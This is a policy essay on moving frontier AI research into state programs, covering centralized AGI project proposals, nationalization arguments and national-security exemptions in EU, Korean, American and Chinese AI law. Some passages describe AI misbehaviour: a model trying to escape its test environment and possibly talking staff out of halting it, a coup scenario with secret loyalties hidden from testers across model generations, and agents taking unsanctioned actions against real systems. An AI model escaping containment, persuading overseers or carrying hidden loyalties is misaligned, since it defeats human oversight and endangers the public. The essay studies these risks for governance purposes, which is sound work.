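Some people would welcome a government takeover, which would be an improvement if the state did this research more safely than companies do. Suppose Congress banned 80 units of private research and set up a state project to do all of it. The leakage rate would be 100% by design, and the net reduction in danger would be 80 × (1 − h), where h is again the danger of state research compared with private research. With h at 0.5 the danger falls by 40 units, and with h at 2 it rises by 80. Supporters of a state project need reasons to expect h to be below 1.

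### One project instead of several

Competing companies have a reason to cut corners, because a company that stops to test a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. Hastings-Woodhouse imagines a single US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. Such a project could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it without fear of being overtaken by a domestic rival.

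The safety gain from merging private efforts into one state project may be smaller than it looks. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that teams inside one project can race each other, and that regulation can restrain several companies at once. Competition sometimes helps safety too, since companies scrutinize their rivals' systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

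A single project would not end the race with China either. Pooling American chips might lengthen the US lead and give the project time to slow down later. But China might pool its own chips in response, and it would be politically hard to pause a project that a government founded to beat China. Forethought can't tell which effect would be larger.

The security argument for state control is that a company can't defend itself against a foreign intelligence service. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop such a service from stealing model weights. A single project would also have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them. But it would be a more valuable target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several companies,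 or require them to protect themselves. RAND's finding is a good reason for the government to help with security, but that is a much smaller step than taking over the research.

Supporters also want the people who control advanced AI to answer to an elected government. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and Congress can cut a state project's budget or write its rules into law. How much control this provides depends on how the project is run internally.

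### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should start such a project, and instead proposes seven features that would make one less dangerous:

1. Technical teams report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they scale up computing by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on a list of dangerous ones. Staff who disagree with a decision have a formal way to contest it and legal protection if they do.
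2. Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run. Before each new stage, the team must make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is safe.
3. A civilian-led board of technical experts, with binding powers from Congress, decides whether to train larger models and whether to use new ones in research.
4. An audit team checks how the project manages risk, while a separate team estimates the probability of a catastrophe at each stage.
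5. A group outside the core project develops ways to verify international agreements on AI, such as controls built into chips.
6. An intelligence and planning division tracks foreign progress and prepares for crises. It stays separate from the developers, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster.
7. A plan for automated research, which the board must approve, sets limits on the authority of AI systems and on how much they may speed up the work.

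A pause might begin when an engineer notices a half-trained model trying to break out of its test environment. The engineer tells a designated colleague, who stops the run. That colleague has no contact with the model while on duty, so the model can't talk them out of stopping the run. The engineer then has perhaps an hour to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams. If those teams find the threat credible, the case goes to the board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board makes the final decision on whether to resume.

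The seventh feature would in effect limit automated AI research inside the state. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a hard cap on how much AI speeds up research, because if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it.

The proposals draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, in which the interviewer prepares questions but can depart from them. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't report how many experts took part, who they were, how she chose them, or how she analyzed their answers, so readers can't tell whether most of the experts supported a given feature or only one suggested it.

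A government might also be unwilling to adopt the features. Nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse expects that following these rules would delay AGI. In 2024 a congressional commission called for a project like the Manhattan Project so that the United States could race to AGI. Officials with that aim would not welcome a board that could stop them. The board would also need more power than its nearest equivalent for nuclear weapons facilities, whose recommendations the Energy Department can reject.

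### A workforce that cannot refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse mostly sets aside the danger that a single project would give a few people too much power. Forethought considers this the main reason to avoid one, and its *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how that could happen.

Even a dictator needs soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, go on strike or warn others. AI systems that surpass the best human experts, together with robots for physical work, could replace them all. If developers trained those systems to obey one leader, that leader could seize and keep power without anyone's cooperation. Forethought estimates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain by 2030, a company could probably afford to run millions or even billions of copies.

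Automating AI research adds to the danger by removing the people best placed to notice a plot. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, the US government puts all frontier AI development under a single director in 2030. Once he has a model that can improve itself, he gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that obey only him. He orders them to build a secret loyalty to him into future models, and each generation passes it on to the next. Outside testers can't find it, because the project is far ahead of them in techniques for hiding it. The military puts the models into its drones, tanks and communication networks. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director sends combat robots to surround the White House.

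The head of a private company could take most of the same steps. Forethought considers company executives the people most likely to plant secret loyalties, so keeping the research in private companies doesn't remove the danger. But a single project would lose the protections that come from having several developers. When developers have similar models, they can check one another's work, and a military can buy from more than one of them. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best models, which gives more people access to them.

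The scenario requires AI far more capable than today's and, in most versions, armed forces that use it widely. Researchers have already trained models to hide their intentions, though in 2025 Forethought described this deception as basic and easy to discover. The case therefore rests mainly on reasoning about what leaders could do and would be tempted to do.

Forethought concludes, with great uncertainty, that a single Western project would probably be harmful on balance. Much depends on how the danger of a coup compares with the danger of losing control of AI. The researchers put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do, and they accept that a single project could be the better choice if that chance is high enough. Someone who thinks that disaster is likely, and that one project would be more careful than several, could reasonably prefer to risk the concentration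 of power.

The leakage formula misses this objection because it adds up research unit by unit. A hundred units of research in one project can leave a small group with no rival strong enough to restrain it, which is much less likely if five projects have 20 units each. If C stands for the extra danger from concentrating power, then:

net reduction in danger = R(1 − Lh) − C

In the example where a state project takes over all 80 units at half the danger, the country is safer only if C is below 40.

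Most of Forethought's suggestions for a central project are ways to reduce C. They include a public-private partnership instead of nationalization, several organizations selling access to the project's models, and oversight by legislators, courts and ideally allied countries. The project could also limit itself to pretraining and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. Forethought admits that a project might ignore such rules once it had enormous power, whereas competitors are harder to abolish.

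Several governments could also share one project, so that no single president or general commanded it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this idea and includes a draft treaty, but Forethought describes the series as work in progress and doesn't currently plan to develop it further.

### Civilian ownership and security programs

Public ownership also appeals to people who worry more about billionaires than about foreign spies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for it from the left, describing AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. He cites a senior Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and notes that many people suspect such warnings of being advertising. The public can't see inside the companies to check, and Ackerman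 considers their owners untrustworthy in either case. When some readers thought he wanted a bailout, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing and called the matter "a sovereignty question".

Ackerman's route to public ownership could leave the military in control of AI, which he doesn't want. In *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in his newsletter Forever Wars in November 2025, he argued that if AI is vital to national security, as the industry claims, it is too important to leave to billionaires. He proposed using a defense law to take control, with the military gaining "operational control" of data centers. He hoped that this would begin "defense conversion", the turning of military industry to civilian purposes, but admitted that he had no full program. Generals who already ran the data centers would be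 well placed to resist conversion.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) propose a more developed civilian plan in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). If the two companies fail financially, the government would turn them into national laboratories. Congress would oversee the research, while local or regional bodies would run the computing like a water or power utility. The laboratories would cooperate instead of training competing models at ever larger scales, and would try to make AI useful to the public instead of pursuing AGI. This kind of nationalization would itself slow the research that most worries supporters of limits.

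Government ownership of shares would change much less. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take half the stock of the large AI companies and use its votes and board seats to block harmful decisions. The research would stay in the companies, where a limit would still apply to it, so none of it would move into state programs. But the government would profit when the companies grew. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) warns that this would encourage the government to remove regulations, and points out that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy. The paper favors a publicly built model, like Switzerland's Apertus, that competes with private ones, though it concedes that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the best models on performance.

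Adam Thierer opposes all of these forms of ownership in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that competition reveals which ideas work, and that under public ownership officials would have to choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He also sees dangers to free speech and national competitiveness, and prefers broad taxes or general regulation. People who want automated AI research to slow down are partly seeking less innovation. The danger to free speech is harder for them to dismiss, because a government that owned the main AI systems could influence what millions of people read.

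Most of the benefits that Schneier and Sanders promise depend on openness. They want open models, public scrutiny and AI that ordinary people can use, and a classified program could offer very little of this. But protecting model weights from theft requires some secrecy, so a government that wants both strong security and public accountability has to give up some of each.

Civilian agencies can do military work, as the US Energy Department does when some of its national laboratories design nuclear weapons. Hastings-Woodhouse wants civilians to lead the board, but she would also cut the data centers off from outside networks and suggests that the National Security Agency could carry emergency messages. A civilian project to build AGI could end up resembling a security program unless the law specified who sets its goals, who may inspect it and what its staff may publish. If Congress restricted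 companies without deciding any of this, defense agencies would have a head start, because by July 2025 the Pentagon had already awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

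## National-security exemptions in European, American and Korean AI law

Defense agencies could make more use of that head start if the law exempted them. The European Union and South Korea already regulate developers of powerful AI models. So do California, New York and Illinois (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). These laws require developers to assess dangers, publish safety plans or report incidents. None of them limits automated AI research, so their exemptions can't yet have moved restricted work into state programs. The wording of the exemptions still matters because legislators copy one another. For example, the FRONTIER bill in Congress repeats a California clause that excludes lawful federal government activity.

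Suppose an existing model autonomously trains its successor with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In the commercial run, a company does this and sells the new model to the public. In the contract run, the same company does it for a defense ministry, the new model's only customer. In the ministry run, the ministry does it in its own laboratory. A model that learned to break out of its test environment could be equally dangerous in all three runs, but the legal duties differ greatly.

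### The EU AI Act

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act does not affect member states' authority over national security, whatever kind of body they entrust with the work. It also exempts any AI system sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a private company or a public body.

The word "exclusively" matters most for products with mixed uses, which recital 24 in the Act's preamble covers. A company that sells one system to both an army and banks has to comply with the Act, although the army's own use stays exempt. Police who borrow an army system for ordinary law enforcement have to bring it into compliance. An army can modify a civilian product and use it for defense without complying.

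In the contract run, then, the company can rely on this exemption only if it sells the model to nobody else. Frontier models are expensive to train, and developers normally spread the expense over many civilian customers. Here the ministry would have to pay for everything. But the company could still reuse what its engineers learned, such as a new training method, in its next commercial model, and the Act would cover only that later model. The condition does not affect the ministry run, since the ministry never meant to sell the model.

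The EU AI Act regulates both AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, and general-purpose AI models, the trained networks inside them, but its exemption for exclusive military use covers only systems. A lawyer could therefore argue that a company paid to supply a model under a government contract still has a model provider's duties. Article 2(3) probably exempts the work anyway, because it protects member states' authority over national security, and a state can entrust a national security task to a company.

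The Act's research exclusions do not depend on a military purpose. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that developers create and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A company might claim this exemption for a model that does AI research in-house and never reaches a customer, though improving its products isn't obviously scientific research, and the preamble treats product development separately. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, which is when an autonomous training run takes place, but it does not exempt tests in real-world conditions.

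It is less clear whether the EU AI Act covers a model that its developer never releases. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to providers that place a model on the EU market. Under Recital 97, those duties shouldn't apply to a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others, and it doesn't affect people's rights. If an in-house model does most of the work of building the products that a company sells, it is arguably essential to providing them. The company could answer that customers receive only the successor model, which the Act already covers. Recitals guide interpretation but don't create duties, so the company would have a reasonable case.

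The company takes on further duties for the commercial run once it plans to sell the successor in the EU. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations carries systemic risk, meaning its capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which may be before training ends. It must also evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks, including those from development. These duties are hard to reconcile with Article 2(8). Even if they prevail over it, the company doesn't need a person to approve any step of the run.

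### The Council of Europe's convention and South Korea's AI Basic Act

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Unlike the American bills, which concentrate on companies, the treaty focuses first on governments. Article 3 requires each country that joins to apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, but gives the country more choice in how it addresses risks from other companies. Without exemptions, the treaty would bind a run by a ministry or its contractor more tightly than a commercial run.

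Article 3(4) of the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defense from the treaty altogether, because the Council's founding statute keeps defense out of the organization's work. Under Article 3(2), a country "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and the country's democratic institutions. A government could therefore choose to apply the treaty to an intelligence agency's training run, but the treaty would not cover one conducted by a defense ministry.

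Article 3(3) of the Council of Europe's AI convention also excludes research on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most of a company's automated research run would therefore fall outside the treaty too, though the treaty might apply to a test that let a model act freely on other people's computers.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers whose systems pass 10<sup>26</sup> training operations must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The Act's definition of an AI business includes state agencies, so a civilian ministry that supplied AI to others could have the same duties. But the Act defines a developer as someone who develops and provides AI, so these duties may not cover a model kept in-house.

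Article 4 of South Korea's AI Basic Act exempts AI that is developed and used only for national defense or national security and is specified by presidential decree. The model in the contract and ministry runs would be exempt if it met both conditions.

The Korean exemption is narrower than the European one for civilian models that an army later adopts. Under the EU Act, the army's use of such a model is exempt. The Korean Act exempts AI only if it is both developed and used solely for defense or security, so a model built for civilians seems to remain subject to the Act. But a decree specifies which military AI is exempt, so the Korean government can adjust the exemption without a vote in parliament.

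### What American states can reach

California's SB 53 relies heavily on companies to design their own safety practices. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) describes an approach in which companies disclose the evidence for those practices and government bodies check their claims. SB 53 covers some of the work that companies do before release, since large developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. A commercial developer that used a frontier model to train a successor would have to include the dangers of doing so in these summaries.

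California can't impose these duties on a federal agency. Under a constitutional doctrine dating to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), states can't regulate the federal government's operations unless Congress clearly allows it. If the Department of War carried out the ministry's run at a laboratory in California, the state could not require a safety plan or fine the department for not producing one.

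Federal contractors have less protection from state law than federal agencies do. States can usually apply a general law to contractors, as long as it doesn't single them out or regulate federal operations directly. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it easier for federal contract workers at one nuclear site to claim compensation, because it placed costs on the federal government that other employers didn't bear. SB 53 applies to large developers whoever their customers are, so it more easily meets the requirement not to single out contractors.

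SB 53, however, excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it gives way where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. Federal contracts can therefore limit what California learns about a developer's models. If the contract for a secret model forbids the company to tell anyone outside the contracting department that the model exists, the company could omit that model from its summaries to the state, but it would still have to report on its other models.

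New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach, and the same constitutional doctrine prevents it from regulating federal agencies. A company that trains models for the Department of War is still a developer under the state law, but federal secrecy rules override any conflicting duty to report.

Congress could also override the state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers to report incidents or disclose catastrophic risks, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared in December would override stronger state laws, but the dispute over whether federal law should do so continues. The Great American AI Act, a draft analyzed in the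 Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, also addresses it. If Congress overrode the state laws, a contractor's duties would depend only on the federal text.

### The three bills in Congress

The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has no blanket exemption for defense or intelligence developers in its definitions or reporting duties, and the Office of Rep. Trahan lists none elsewhere in the bill. But the definitions make the bill hard to apply to the ministry run. A developer must be an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and a model is covered only if someone offers or uses it in such commerce. A weapons laboratory that built a model for its own use could say that it does not operate in commerce and that nobody offers or uses the model there.

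Even if the laboratory counted as a developer, the stricter duties probably would not apply to it. They cover only developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and a government department is funded by a budget rather than sales. Like SB 53, the bill also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk.

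In the contract run, the company clearly operates in commerce. If the Department of War planned to use the model for lawful cyberattacks on an enemy, the company would not have to count damage to the enemy as a catastrophic risk. It would probably still have to plan for the model escaping its control during training, because that danger comes from the company's own work. The company might argue that everything it does under the contract is federal activity. The bill doesn't define "federal activity", so the dispute could end up in court.

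The July text also protects secrets by letting a company postpone the public report on a model it supplies under national security confidentiality. The company must still send the report to the new Under Secretary of Commerce, a civilian official, by the time it supplies the model.

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a developer's work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only after a new finding, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. The Secretary could in principle use such an order to stop the contract run, but one department would then be halting another's project, and the President could tell the Secretary not to.

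An exemption would matter more in the SAFE AI draft, because it is the only one of the three bills that would let a regulator restrict automated AI research. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the draft's duties as applying to "frontier labs" and mentions national security only as something that dangerous AI threatens. Hashim and colleagues mention no defense exemption in any of the three bills. If the SAFE AI draft covers companies whoever their customers are, a cap could apply to the commercial and contract runs. It probably would not apply to the ministry run, because federal agencies are not companies.

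The sponsors of the SAFE draft are still asking for comments, so they could add an exemption later. Excluding work "for" a defense agency would exempt a run done under contract from a cap, whereas excluding work "by" a defense agency would exempt only a run by the ministry itself, which the bill may not cover anyway.

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a model is released, so its coverage would depend on what counts as a release. In the commercial run, the company clearly releases the model. Delivery to one military customer might or might not count. The ministry run involves no release, so a rule of this kind could miss it even if Congress wrote no exemption.

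The table shows how far each law or bill would reach. In the American rows, the ministry is the Department of War.

| Law or bill | Commercial run | Contract run | Ministry run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Applies, mainly through duties tied to sale | Probably exempt if nobody else gets the model | Exempt |
| Council of Europe convention | Mostly excluded until the model is available for use | Outside the treaty | Outside the treaty |
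| Korea's AI Basic Act | Applies | Exempt if the decree covers the model | Exempt if the decree covers the model |
| California's SB 53 | Applies | Applies unless it conflicts with the federal contract | Can't apply |
| New York's RAISE Act | Applies | Applies unless federal law overrides it | Can't apply |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Would apply | Would apply, with delayed public reports | Probably wouldn't apply |
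| SAFE AI draft | Would apply, possibly with a cap | Would apply unless Congress exempts contractors | Probably wouldn't apply |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Depends on whether delivery counts as release | Probably no release to approve |

The ministry's training run falls outside these laws almost everywhere, but often for reasons other than a national-security exemption. Several duties begin only when a developer sells or releases a model, and others depend on revenue or commercial activity. Deleting the exemption would therefore leave much of the gap in place. To cover the ministry's run, a legislature would have to name government bodies in the law and apply the duty to training itself.

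### Why legislators exempt security work

The EU AI Act exempts national security partly because the Treaty on European Union makes it the sole responsibility of each member state, which limited the EU's authority to regulate it. Recital 24 of the Act gives this reason and adds that public international law is a better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. This second point is a sensible reason to leave decisions about weapons to the law of war, but a weaker reason to exempt an autonomous training run, because the law of war mainly governs how armed forces fight and has little to do with how a laboratory tests software.

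The treaty also doesn't exempt an activity from EU law merely because its aim is national security. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in its *Privacy International* judgment of October 2020, which held that EU law covered British rules requiring telecommunications companies to hand data to intelligence agencies. The ruling did not extend to surveillance that a state carried out itself, without imposing duties on companies. The AI Act's exemption is broader, because it applies whatever type of entity does the work. A member state that wanted similar rules for its contractors would have to pass its own law.

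Secrecy is a practical reason for exemptions everywhere. A public report on a military model could reveal its capabilities and weaknesses to an enemy, but this only justifies keeping the report from the public. The delayed reports in the July FRONTIER text show that a law can protect a secret and still require a developer to disclose it to a regulator. An intelligence agency might still object, because each additional official who sees a secret makes a leak somewhat more likely. Legislators could respond by requiring those officials to hold security clearances.

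Governments also want to act quickly in a crisis. An army that discovers an attack on its networks may not be able to wait weeks for a regulator to approve a defensive tool. The need for speed supports an emergency waiver for a particular model, but not a permanent exemption for a training program that takes months or years to plan.

Digital rights groups, including the network European Digital Rights, attacked the AI Act's exemption as a loophole that governments could use for intrusive surveillance. They worried mainly about how governments use AI on people, and a government that decides whether its own use counts as "national security" has an obvious interest in saying that it does. Automated research raises a further objection, because its danger depends little on its purpose. A model that can hack its way out of a laboratory can do so whether its developer meant it for banks or for the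 army. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that developers establish a model's capabilities in training, and every product built on the model inherits them.

The same objection applies to the exclusions for research. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten test runs, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people. These happened during capability testing, which laws triggered by a model's release tend not to regulate. The European exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but that phrase describes tests a developer plans, and does not clearly describe a model reaching real systems when nobody intended it to.

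Exemptions matter only where there are rules to be exempt from, and most places have few. Schwab and colleagues examined provisions from twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that influence AI policy but host no frontier developer. They read laws, official guidance, national strategies and proposals, and also recorded where a jurisdiction had no provision. Sixteen of the twenty addressed at least three of the study's four subjects: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to have their models evaluated, which the study counts separately from risk assessment.

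In such countries a defense ministry hardly needs an exemption to do its own training run. The prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found dealt with what people do with AI nearly four times as often as with what an AI system can do. A law against using AI for fraud, for example, would not stop a company or a ministry from training a model autonomously. Defense ministries may have stricter secret rules that a study of published texts would miss.

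An exemption in these jurisdictions would also displace little frontier research for now, because they have no frontier developers to restrict. According to the study, most of the world's most capable general-purpose models come from developers in the United States and China. Whether limits push that research into state programs will therefore depend far more on American and Chinese rules than on the better-known EU exemption.

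## Internal development and state research under China's AI rules

China has no national law devoted to AI. Ministry regulations and a few articles in broader laws govern its developers, and most of these rules apply only when a company offers something to the public. Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) described work on a comprehensive AI law as stalled. In November 2026 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up that work, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

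The gap in the present rules is clearest when a company uses its best model only internally. For example, a Chinese developer with a popular chatbot might let one of its models autonomously train a successor, then use the successor only for its own research.

### Rules that apply to public services

The Interim Measures for generative AI services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*) are the main rules for companies like this one. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them in July 2023 with the agreement of six other government bodies. Article 2 covers the use of generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, research institutions and other organizations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the mainland public. A company that serves only foreign customers is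 therefore outside the Measures too.

The exclusion was deliberate. The April 2023 draft referred to "developing" generative AI products as well as using them to serve the public, as shown in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), a side-by-side comparison by the law firm Han Kun. The final text dropped "developing" and added the exclusion. *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), by three of the firm's lawyers, attributes the change to public comments and says it greatly lightens the burden on companies while they are developing a model.

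The in-house successor is probably outside the Measures, however many people use the company's existing chatbot. The wording leaves some doubt, because the exclusion describes organizations that have not served the public, and this company has. But 段 and colleagues read it as excluding any development or use of the technology that doesn't serve the public. The article's opening words support that reading, since they cover only the provision of a service. If the company later offers the successor to the public, some duties also apply to how it was trained, such as the duty to use data from lawful sources.

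The older algorithm rules, in force since March 2022, also apply only to companies that use algorithms, including generative ones, to provide internet information services (DigiChina's English translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, 2022). A company whose service could sway public opinion must file details with the regulator within ten working days of providing it, so a model that stays in-house does not trigger the filing requirement.

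Labelling rules followed in September 2025. According to AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), they apply to online service providers already subject to the algorithm rules, the Interim Measures or a separate set of rules on synthetic media. If an older model writes training text for its successor, the company doesn't have to label that text while it stays inside the company. A national safety standard that took effect two months later, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), likewise applies to generative AI services.

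The Cybersecurity Law has a wider scope. It applies to anyone who builds, operates, maintains or uses a network in mainland China, which would include the network in a company's data center (Article 2, in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*). Under amendments in force since January 2026, the maximum fine for operators of critical infrastructure rose to 10 million yuan (about $1.43 million) for security failures with especially grave consequences. Other operators can be fined up to 2 million yuan after, for example, a large data leak (Library of Congress, *China*, 2026). These duties could lead a developer to protect its model weights from theft, but they don't restrict what its AI agents do on the network.

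The amendments also added Article 20, which commits the state to supporting basic AI research, algorithms, training data and computing power. Jiang (2025) reports in *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision* that legislators also wanted better ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety oversight. Article 20 itself doesn't cap research or require anyone to approve it.

### Ethics review before release

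One set of Chinese rules does apply to research itself. In March 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other bodies issued trial measures on AI ethics review, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. The measures cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. They do not exempt work that never reaches the public.

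The leader of such a project must apply to an ethics committee at the company or institute, or to an outside review center if the committee can't review the project. The application describes the algorithms, data, tests, expected uses and risks, and includes an emergency plan. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse. It must consider whether users can control the system and intervene in its operation, and whether logs record each stage. It can later suspend or end an approved project.

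China's ethics review weakly limits successor training, which the European, American and Korean laws now in force don't limit at all. The measures don't list loss of control over an AI system as a risk, although it could count as a danger to public order or to life. A project leader who sees no ethical risk may also never apply for review.

The reviewers also include the company's own people. General ethics measures from 2023 still govern the makeup of the committees and require at least seven members, including some from other organizations. CSET translated the measures as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025).

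Approval covers a project's plan, so a committee could approve a plan for AI systems to train their successors autonomously. Follow-up reviews can be up to 12 months apart, long enough for several generations of models if the research moves quickly, though the project leader must report changes in risk between reviews. Two committee members can approve a minor change under a simplified procedure, so how closely the next model is reviewed depends largely on whether the company presents it as a minor change or a new project.

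Riskier work also needs approval from a panel of outside experts. The ministry's own explanation, MIIT's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), lists the development of:

- systems that integrate people with machines and strongly affect behavior, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can mobilize public opinion or guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health.

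An AI system that chooses experiments and starts training runs makes decisions with a high degree of autonomy. An AI laboratory is less clearly a setting with risks to safety or health, a phrase that more naturally describes roads and hospitals. CSET summarizes the matching item in the 2023 list as covering systems that could endanger human life. The Chinese wording allows a somewhat broader reading, because the description of the settings ends with 等 ("and the like"). A regulator who feared that a successor system might escape human control could say that the item covers its training. Neither the measures nor the ministry's explanation mentions AI that develops other AI.

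The item on public opinion may cover more frontier research, because it depends on what a model can do, whether or not anyone releases it. A strong language model can write persuasive political messages even if only its developer uses it. The measures waive the expert review when another approval or filing process, such as the one for generative AI services, already checks a project's ethics. A model that never serves the public doesn't go through that process, so on a literal reading it could need the experts' approval when a public chatbot would not. Regulators may not read the item this way, and a panel that did would probably look for political dangers before technical ones.

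The system is also new. In May 2026 MIIT began a pilot program in selected provinces to work out how to carry out the reviews. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) gives algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as examples of the risks that prompted it. Committees set up with those problems in mind may be poorly prepared to review a model that designs its own successor.

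### State laboratories and the military

Several kinds of institution do state research in China. The Chinese Academy of Sciences runs civilian institutes under the State Council, the country's cabinet. Universities and newer national laboratories also do AI research. The National University of Defense Technology and the Academy of Military Sciences answer to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. State-owned defense groups such as China Electronics Technology Group build systems for the military, which also buys from private companies.

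The Interim Measures exclude internal development and state research as long as the work doesn't serve the public. The drafters therefore didn't need a defense exemption like the one in the EU AI Act. A private company that trained a model solely for the army would fall outside the Measures for the same reason as a company that trained one for its own engineers.

Ethics review covers civilian state laboratories. When their work needs review by the expert panel, state-owned companies under the central government and institutes directly under central bodies apply to the ministry responsible for them, while other organizations apply to their province. A ministry could therefore organize the review of research it had ordered. At least some institutes have passed the rules on to their staff. For example, the CAS Institute of Physics reprints the 2026 measures in full in *警钟长鸣*, its bulletin on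 discipline and research integrity.

It is less clear whether the reviews cover military laboratories. The Central Military Commission's science and technology committee was one of the ten bodies that issued the 2023 measures, and the phrase "scientific research institutions" could include a military institute. But applications for expert review go to provincial departments or State Council ministries, and the commission is subordinate to neither. The 2023 measures also require people to handle matters involving national security or state secrets under the relevant laws, and they give priority to special rules for a particular field. The military may conduct its own reviews under unpublished rules.

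Article 54 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, leaves the Central Military Commission to write separate measures for protecting military data "in accordance with this Law". Article 53 applies the state secrets law to data that involve such secrets. The law defines data as any record of information, according to DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, so the term is broad enough to cover training data, model weights and the logs of AI agents. If a company trained a model on army data, the commission's rules would probably cover those data, while civilian regulators remained responsible for the company's commercial data.

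Article 54 deals only with data protection, so it does not exempt military AI research from a limit. But it does show that when a civilian law might apply to the armed forces, Chinese legislators leave the detailed rules to the military's own command. If they did the same with a limit on successor training, the commission would decide how strictly to restrict its own laboratories.

### Party control

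The Chinese Communist Party can restrict research without passing a law. The Central Military Commission is both a Party body and a state body, with the same members in each role. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), is also both. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* identifies the CAC with the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party office. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* lists that office among the law's principal drafters and marks it with a hammer and sickle. The officials who write the public rules can therefore also pass on unpublished Party instructions.

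The Party also has members and committees inside the organizations that do the research. In state-owned companies, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the managers make them. Private companies must allow Party members to organize, though their Party branches usually have less influence over business decisions.

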